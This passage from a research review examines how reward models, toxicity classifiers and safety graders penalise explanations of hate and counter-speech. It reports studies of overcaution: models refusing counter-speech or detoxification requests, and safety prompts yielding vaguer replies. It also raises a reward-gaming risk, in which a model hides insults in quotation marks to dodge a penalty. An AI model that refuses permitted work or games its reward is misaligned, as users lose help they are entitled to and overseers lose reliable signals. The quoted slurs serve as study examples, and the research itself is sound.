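The 79 per cent also measures HARM's agreement with the ordering it was trained on. The version that reached this figure was trained only on pairs from the first and third levels, so the comparison between the second and third was new to it, but both comparisons follow the same rule that more information makes a better explanation. People followed that rule for 59 per cent of offensive posts. By that standard, HARM puts the third level first 20 percentage points too often, while ArmoRM did so 31 points too rarely. HARM's training would also have led it to favour the explanation that accuses the customer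 at the post office.

A fairer test would measure how often HARM and ArmoRM match people's preferences on individual pairs of answers. Some pairs should compare an explanation that exposes a stereotype with an answer that repeats it approvingly, because a model that had merely learned to score stereotypes highly would fail on these.

Vecchi and colleagues used HARM only to score finished explanations. They suggest using it to train a language model, but warn that this may raise new safety problems. A model trained with HARM might explain racist jokes better, or it might start finding stereotypes in harmless ones.

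### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues looked for penalties on individual words. They tested ten open reward models, including ArmoRM and URM, with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, including parts of words and symbols. There were about 128,000 answers for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

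Two reward models from the same developer gave some names for groups of people scores among their lowest. In the one based on Gemma, "LOVE" was among the highest-scoring words at 4.6, and the lowest scores went mainly to slurs and words for violence. "Blacks" was also among the lowest at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. In the one based on Llama, the lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" scored −11.3, lower than "raping" at −10.7.

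Any group of people, such as plumbers, would be an odd answer to this question, so a low score isn't necessarily a mistake. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. They ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models' scores on a similar question placed it about 6,600th on average. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they also saw pictures, but neither fact seems likely to explain so large a difference.

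The lowest-scoring two-word answers suggest that reward models may penalize any mention of a group. In the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers both to a question about the greatest thing ever and to one about the worst. If the model had simply learned that Jews are bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. The evidence is thin, since both times the word was paired with a piece of computer code, which would have lowered the score anyway. But a penalty on naming groups would be a problem for counter-speech, which often has to name the group it defends.

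Christian and colleagues suspect that minority group names occur too often in the answers people reject during harmlessness training. They couldn't confirm this because reward model developers document their training data poorly.

This method covers the whole vocabulary, so the researchers couldn't choose words to suit their argument, but it scores each word without a sentence around it. A reward model could give "homosexuals" a very low score as a one-word answer and still give a high score to a paragraph explaining why a remark about gay people is hateful. The method also can't distinguish between use and mention, because that depends on context. The study of explanations tests something much closer to what reward models do in practice, and the single-word results mainly make it more plausible that particular words contribute to the low scores.

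### Where the penalty might come from

Some of the penalty may come from the language model that a reward model is built on, as well as from rejected answers, so adding pairs in which the better answer quotes or discusses hate may not remove all of it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models keep some of the original model's leanings. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when the preference data and training process were identical, and the paper traced it to the original language models.

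These results concern freedom and love rather than slurs, so they don't prove that an aversion to offensive words has the same origin. But they are a reason not to generalise too far from ArmoRM and URM, which are both built on Llama 3 models, because a Gemma-based reward model might treat explanations of hate differently.

A reward model that penalises talk of stereotypes may still favour answers that depend on them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes tests in which a reward model scored several completions of a text, one of them stereotyped, and the highest-scoring completion counted as the model's choice. Preferences varied between reward models, but some had evidently absorbed stereotypes. This is compatible with the results for explanations, because a completion can rely on a stereotype without using any offensive words, while an explanation has to state the stereotype.

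### Graders that follow a written policy

Developers can also replace learned preferences with written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional safety classifier learns only from labelled examples, without being given the policy it is meant to enforce. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead read a policy together with the text and reason about how it applies before classifying the text. If the grader flags condemnations of hate, a developer can add an exception to the policy without retraining the model.

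The poor results of the language models that judged explanations of hate are weak evidence against this approach. Those models had a scoring guide on faithfulness and clarity, but were told not to reason before answering. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online safety organisation ROOST, instead recommends asking for a short rationale, on the grounds that the model then considers the rules more carefully.

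The guide also advises developers to describe what is allowed as well as what is forbidden, and to include four to six examples close to the boundary. This can protect discussion of harmful material. For example, a sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers forbids encouraging the challenges but allows a question about why one is dangerous, or a news report about injuries. Under another sample policy, on spam, the grader lowers the severity by one step if a case is unclear. In contrast, Meta's guidance to its reviewers on unclear hate speech leaned towards removal.

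The guide is less helpful on hate. Its only example is a sample verdict against a text because it "compares a protected class to animals". A grader that applied this wording literally might also flag "My manager called Muslims rats", because it contains such a comparison. Annotators had the same difficulty when they had to mark on a form whether a comment contained an attack. A better rule would flag a text only if the writer makes or endorses the comparison, and would list the complaint about the manager as an example of permitted text.

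It is unclear whether the grader would follow such a rule reliably. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard matched the correct labels more often than its general model gpt-5-thinking when both had to apply several policies at once, but gives no separate result for quoted or discussed hate in either the announcement or the guide. The best evidence that written exceptions work for hate is still the experiment in which GPT-4 flagged fewer replies after its prompt explained the difference between use and mention. Chance and Chang's results for reclaimed slurs were less encouraging.

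OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a grader that works from the policy alone. Such a grader is also slow and expensive. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small classifiers to select relevant texts, which an internal grader called Safety Reasoner then reviews. The same process would work well for counter-speech, because the grader could clear a denunciation of hate that the classifier had wrongly selected.

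However, Safety Reasoner learned from human experts as well as written rules, because OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched theirs. If the experts had tended to treat quoted hate as a violation, the grader could have learned to interpret policies the same way.

Laboratories also publish rules for what their own models may write. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's summary of the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models should avoid hateful content "directed at protected groups". This is a better starting point than a rule about what a text contains, because an explanation of a racist joke isn't directed at the people the joke insults.

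*SpecEval* (2025) uses language models to judge whether other models follow specifications of this kind. The same method could show whether the judges apply the words "directed at" correctly. Researchers could give the judges openly hateful posts, along with the third-level explanations of those posts, and count how often the judges said each broke the rule.

If a grader got this right, its pass-or-fail verdict would also avoid penalising explanations that name the stereotype, because every answer that follows the policy would get the same reward. But the verdict wouldn't favour those explanations over vague ones, so the developer would need another score to reward the more informative answer. If that score came from ArmoRM, it would bring back the penalty.

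## Training language models to write counter-speech under a toxicity penalty

A reward that penalises explanations of racist jokes could also penalise replies that refute hateful claims. This matters most when developers train a model specifically to write counter-speech, because toxicity classifiers often mistake it for hate. But developers also have a good reason to penalise toxicity here, because people who answer hate online are often abusive themselves, and a model that imitated them would be abusive too.

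### How CoARL learns to answer hate

In *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built CoARL, which combines a toxicity penalty with two other rewards. They trained an 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5 in three stages.

The first stage teaches the model what a hateful post implies. To reply well to "Always quiet before the headscarves show up", the model has to recognise that the post refers to Muslims and implies they are disruptive, though it states neither. The model trains on offensive statements paired with written explanations, and learns to describe the target, the speaker's intention, the implied meaning, the power difference between speaker and target, how offensive the statement is, and how its targets might feel and think.

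In the second stage, the team froze the model and trained a small set of extra parameters to write replies. Their dataset has 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful statements. Each statement has one positive, one informative, one questioning and one denouncing reply, and the instruction specifies which kind the model should write. For the headscarf remark, a questioning reply might ask why a piece of clothing should be linked to disruption. The annotators who wrote the replies had to avoid threats, name-calling and swearing, so the model learned from polite examples before any penalty applied.

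The third stage is reinforcement learning with PPO, with a reward that is the mean of three scores:

$$r=\frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{1-s}{2}+q+(1-t)\right]$$

Here s is the reply's stance, which runs from −1 (opposes the hateful statement) to 1 (supports it). Argument quality, q, and toxicity, t, both run from 0 to 1. The toxicity score comes from Detoxify, the open classifier that tends to mark any profanity as toxic.

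Only the stance classifier receives the hateful statement. Detoxify scores the reply alone, so only the reply's wording can indicate that a claim is someone else's. The third stage may therefore penalise the model for spelling out stereotypes, which the first stage teaches it to do.

If a reply that states and refutes a stereotype gets a toxicity score of 0.4 and a vague appeal for respect gets 0.1, the difference lowers the first reply's reward by 0.1. The first reply could make up for this with a stance score 0.6 lower or an argument quality score 0.3 higher, but the average quality of the best and worst systems in the study differed by less than 0.24.

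The preprint by Hengle and colleagues reports a starting weight of 0.03 for the penalty on drifting from the original model. If that weight stayed fixed and training reached its theoretical end point, a gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the vague reply by about 28.

### What the toxicity term changed

The actual training changed much less than that. The table shows average scores on the test set. Lower is better for stance and toxicity, and higher is better for quality.

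| | Stance | Argument quality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoARL | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 |
| CoARL without the toxicity reward | −0.130 | 0.823 | 0.107 |
| CoARL without reinforcement learning | −0.112 | 0.815 | 0.101 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | −0.045 | 0.914 | 0.043 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.148 | 0.856 | 0.013 |

In Hengle and colleagues' results, removing the toxicity reward left stance unchanged and lowered quality by 0.001, although they write that it slightly improved both and suggest that some effective replies use offensive language. By these measures, the penalty reduced toxicity without lowering stance or quality. However, Detoxify supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score, the same weakness as in the DeepLearning.AI lab.

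The team did not count how often replies named the hateful claim. The nearest evidence is how closely they matched replies written by people, and the toxicity reward hardly affected that similarity, so most replies probably changed little. But average toxicity would fall by 0.04 if only 4 per cent of the 2,960 test replies, about 118, went from a score near 1 to a score near 0. Those replies could have lost either gratuitous insults or the words they were refuting.

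In a more direct comparison in the preprint, evaluators preferred CoARL to the version without reinforcement learning 72 per cent of the time for relevance, which included addressing the false claims and stereotypes in the hateful statement, and 81 per cent of the time for its arguments. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning made the replies vaguer, but the comparison tests all three rewards together. The published paper leaves this comparison out, and its figures for another differ greatly from the preprint's. Evaluators preferred CoARL's arguments to GPT-3.5's 62 per cent of the time in the preprint and 38 per cent of the time in the published version.

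The stance scores also look doubtful. GPT-4's average of 0.148 would mean that its replies leaned towards agreeing with the hate. That is hard to believe, especially as evaluators preferred CoARL's arguments to GPT-4's only 46 per cent of the time. Even CoARL's score is close to neutral, although nearly all its replies should oppose the hateful statement. The scorer may count a reply as agreement if it repeats a claim or answers it gently. These scores come from an outside service, but the team modelled its own stance classifier on that service, so the part of the reward meant to favour opposition may not detect it reliably.

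### Rewarding the conversation that follows

In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model according to what a classifier predicted would happen after its reply, and used no toxicity score for the reply itself.

One classifier was trained to predict how uncivil the rest of the conversation would be. The measure of incivility gives uncivil comments four times the weight of civil ones. It also counts incivility as worse when it comes from more people, so four uncivil comments from four people count twice as much as four from one. A reply earned a reward of 2 if the classifier predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high.

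A second classifier predicted what the person who posted the hateful comment would do next. The reward was 2 if that person was likely to return without hate, 1 if they were likely to stay away, and 0 if they were likely to return with more hate. Both classifiers were trained on Reddit conversations and took the hateful comment and the reply as input.

Rewarding a reply based on how civil the conversation after it is likely to be doesn't require a judgement about whether the reply itself is toxic. A good classifier will reward replies that quote an insult to reject it if they tend to lead to civil conversations, and will give them a lower reward if they have the real consequence of starting fights.

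The classifiers were inaccurate, however. The first predicted the right level of incivility for 48 per cent of test conversations, slightly less often than if it had always guessed "medium", which would have been right for 49 per cent. When it predicted low incivility, it was right 32 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues argue that such classifiers can still help to choose between two replies, citing earlier work in which similar classifiers did better at that task.

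The team applied the rewards to a small Llama 2 chat model. Two graduate assistants then judged 50 replies from each of three methods:

| Method | Predicted to lead to a civil conversation | Judged suitable | Judged relevant | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a civil outcome and pick the best of ten replies | 86% | 50% | 88% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning for civility | 77% | 74% | 76% | 72% |
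| Further training on counter-speech by experts | 23% | 80% | 68% | 80% |

The classifier's ranking for effectiveness is the exact reverse of the assistants' ranking. The assistants judged only whether a reply seemed likely to work, and they initially agreed on just 64 per cent of cases, so the classifier could be right. But the classifier is so weak that the assistants' ranking is more believable. The replies the classifier chose from sets of ten were often essays or letters that nobody would post under a Reddit comment.

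Rewarding outcomes also introduces errors that a toxicity penalty doesn't have. How people respond depends on who is reading. In a forum hostile to Muslims, any defence of them may attract abuse, and the classifier could then penalise the defence itself. It could also learn that slurs tend to appear in hostile threads, and so still penalise replies that quote them. And a conversation can stay civil without anyone refuting the hate, since a reply that half agreed with the author might be received very well.

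The sample replies suggest that the model could still mention slurs under this reward, but that the reward didn't make its replies specific. One reply repeats a slur for people with intellectual disabilities and explains why it is hurtful, but begins by apologising that it can't take part in such discussions. Another, which the assistants considered good, asks for respect in terms that would suit almost any insult. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024), by some of the same researchers, reports a median specificity of 1.5 out of 5 for what it calls a constrained model. Replies from a model that was simply prompted scored 3.

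### Guardrails and weaker arguments

General instructions to be safe can also make replies vague. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) compared counter-speech that the same model wrote with and without a safety prompt, an instruction to answer with care and respect, avoid harmful or negative content, and promote "fairness and positivity".

They chose the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct because it seemed to have had no safety training. Without the prompt, it gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 safety test requests. The next version gave only 20, which suggested that its developers had added some safety training without announcing it.

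The hateful texts were 227 posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The team broke each post into premises and a conclusion, marked which parts were hateful and which was the weakest, and wrote down the implied stereotype. The model then had to answer the post as a whole or focus on one of these elements.

Seventeen volunteers gave 285 sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 5. The main measure was cogency, meaning how many supporting arguments a reply contained and how logical they were. They also rated relevance, informativeness, and whether the reply was polite and defended the group under attack. The table gives average cogency.

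| What the model had to attack | With safety prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The whole post | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Its weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Its hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| The implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| All replies | 3.04 | 3.38 |

The replies without the safety prompt were more cogent in every row of the table, and the volunteers found them about as polite as those with it. One post calls Black people "things" who can't become civilised. With the prompt, the model wrote that this was harmful and unethical and appealed for a more just society. Without it, the model repeated the claim that Black people are uncivilised but wrote that no scientific evidence supports it.

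The evidence for the overall difference is moderate. The p-value is 0.017, but the team compared four qualities, and a strict correction for this would require a value below 0.0125. Phrases the team associates with empty appeals, such as "let's embrace" and "it is important to", were only somewhat more common in replies written with the prompt, which contained 58.6 per cent of them. The study also tested one small model with one prompt, so it doesn't show what happens when developers train safety into a model.

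The table also suggests a simple remedy. Adding an instruction to attack the implied stereotype raised the cogency score of the model with the safety prompt from 2.78 to 3.27, recovering about two thirds of the loss. Bonaldi and colleagues don't recommend removing guardrails, and this result suggests that developers may not need to.

They also ran 1,626 replies through OpenAI's moderation service. The average harm score was 0.017 for replies that attacked the implied stereotype and 0.008 for those that answered the whole post. Naming a stereotype may therefore raise the score, but a difference this small would have little effect on a reward like CoARL's. The effect might be larger with Detoxify, or with any classifier if the replies contained slurs.

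### Refusals

A model can also fail to write counter-speech by refusing. When Hong and colleagues simply asked Llama 2 for counter-speech, it returned an empty reply to 17 per cent of the hateful comments. The share fell to 8 per cent when they asked for a reply that would keep the conversation civil, and to zero after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Refusals were much rarer in *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025). Only a Cohere model refused, on one dataset, and at most 0.9 per cent of the time. Sexist swear words tended to trigger these refusals, and sometimes led the model to answer as if it were the victim instead of writing counter-speech. The researchers counted refusals by searching for common refusal phrases, so they would have missed replies that politely evaded the task.

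Models more often refuse a related task, rewriting hateful or offensive text to remove the offensive content. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on this task. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 per cent, for Qwen3 30B on one dataset, to 32.5 per cent, for Mixtral on another. The dataset with the most refusals contains many names for groups, which is the likely reason according to the paper.

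Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that when models are trained on harmful requests paired with refusals, they also learn to associate refusal with harmless features of those requests. Someone who asks for help answering a hateful post usually pastes the post into the request, which may therefore contain many of these features. The rates for counter-speech suggest that models can usually distinguish such requests from harmful ones, at least when the request states its purpose.

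### When toxic replies provoke more toxicity

The best argument for a toxicity penalty is what happens after people answer hate rudely. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied 104 hateful Reddit communities in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*. They used a language model to find newcomers whose first comment was hateful and to identify replies that opposed the hate. At the setting they used, about 81 per cent of the replies that the model labelled as counter-speech were labelled correctly.

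Perspective scored the counter-speech as less toxic than hate speech but 88 per cent more toxic than other replies in the same communities. Because Perspective might have been reacting to quoted hate, Hickey and colleagues removed quotations, replaced common slurs with neutral words and scored the replies again. The averages barely changed, so most of the toxicity must have come from something else. Rudeness is the obvious candidate, though Perspective may also have mis-scored dialect or names of groups.

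More toxic replies were more likely to receive toxic answers, whether they were counter-speech, hate speech or neither. This is good evidence that hostile counter-speech tends to be followed by more hostility, but weaker evidence that it causes that hostility, because people may be ruder in threads that were already heated. The team reports the check on quotations only for average toxicity, so some of the "toxic" replies in this part of the study may have been quoting hate.

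A toxicity penalty can't prevent every hostile answer to counter-speech. Even counter-speech with low toxicity scores drew more toxic answers than other replies with equally low scores, presumably because people dislike being contradicted.

Counter-speech still seemed to discourage newcomers from returning. Hickey and colleagues matched newcomers who received it with similar newcomers who got another reply or none, forming 16,513 sets of three. Those who received counter-speech were about two percentage points less likely to post in another discussion in the same community. The reduction also appeared when the team excluded toxic counter-speech. Toxic counter-speech alone was associated with a 12.7-point increase, but the estimate was so uncertain that the increase could be due to chance. The team found no clear evidence that toxicity made counter-speech more or less effective at driving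 newcomers away.

A developer therefore loses no known benefit by training a model not to insult people, and may avoid making some arguments worse. This supports penalising insults, but not calm replies that state the claim they refute.

### Penalising insults but not quotations

Consider four possible replies to someone who has called refugees parasites:

| | Doesn't state the claim | States the claim |
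|---|---|---|
| Doesn't insult the author | "Please show refugees some respect." | "Refugees aren't parasites. Many of them work and pay taxes." |
| Insults the author | "You're a moron." | "Only a moron would call refugees parasites." |

A well-designed penalty would lower the reward for both replies in the bottom row and treat the two in the top row alike. Developers could write a few hundred sets like this and measure how much the insult and the claim each add to the toxicity score. If the claim adds nearly as much as the insult, the classifier is unsuitable as a reward for counter-speech.

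A mild penalty on slurs could be reasonable, provided that it doesn't also discourage the model from saying what the hateful post claimed. A reply can usually refute a claim without repeating the slur, and members of the targeted group may prefer not to read it again.

One possible correction, adapted from the check by Hickey and colleagues, is to remove quotations and neutralise slurs before scoring each reply. This would be risky in training, because a model could learn to escape the penalty by putting its own insults in quotation marks. People would need to read samples of its replies to catch this.

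Another option is to score rebuttal and fairness separately. *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025) has annotators rate "rebuttal" by whether a reply answers specific parts of the hateful message, and "fairness" by whether it avoids swearing and attacks on the author. The reply about refugees working and paying taxes could get a high rating for both. A reward model trained on these ratings would have a direct basis for scoring that reply above an appeal for respect, whereas CoARL's reward has no such basis.

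Researchers still use general toxicity scores to judge counter-speech. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) presents a system that answers hate with retrieved facts, and uses Detoxify to check that the replies are respectful. Such a system often has to state a false claim before correcting it, so Detoxify could penalize its most informative replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) warns that automatic measures have known limitations and calls for evaluation that better reflects human judgement. Language models may make better judges, and *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) examines them in this role. The four replies about refugees would be a simple first test for such a judge, which should rank the one that corrects the claim without an insult above the other three.
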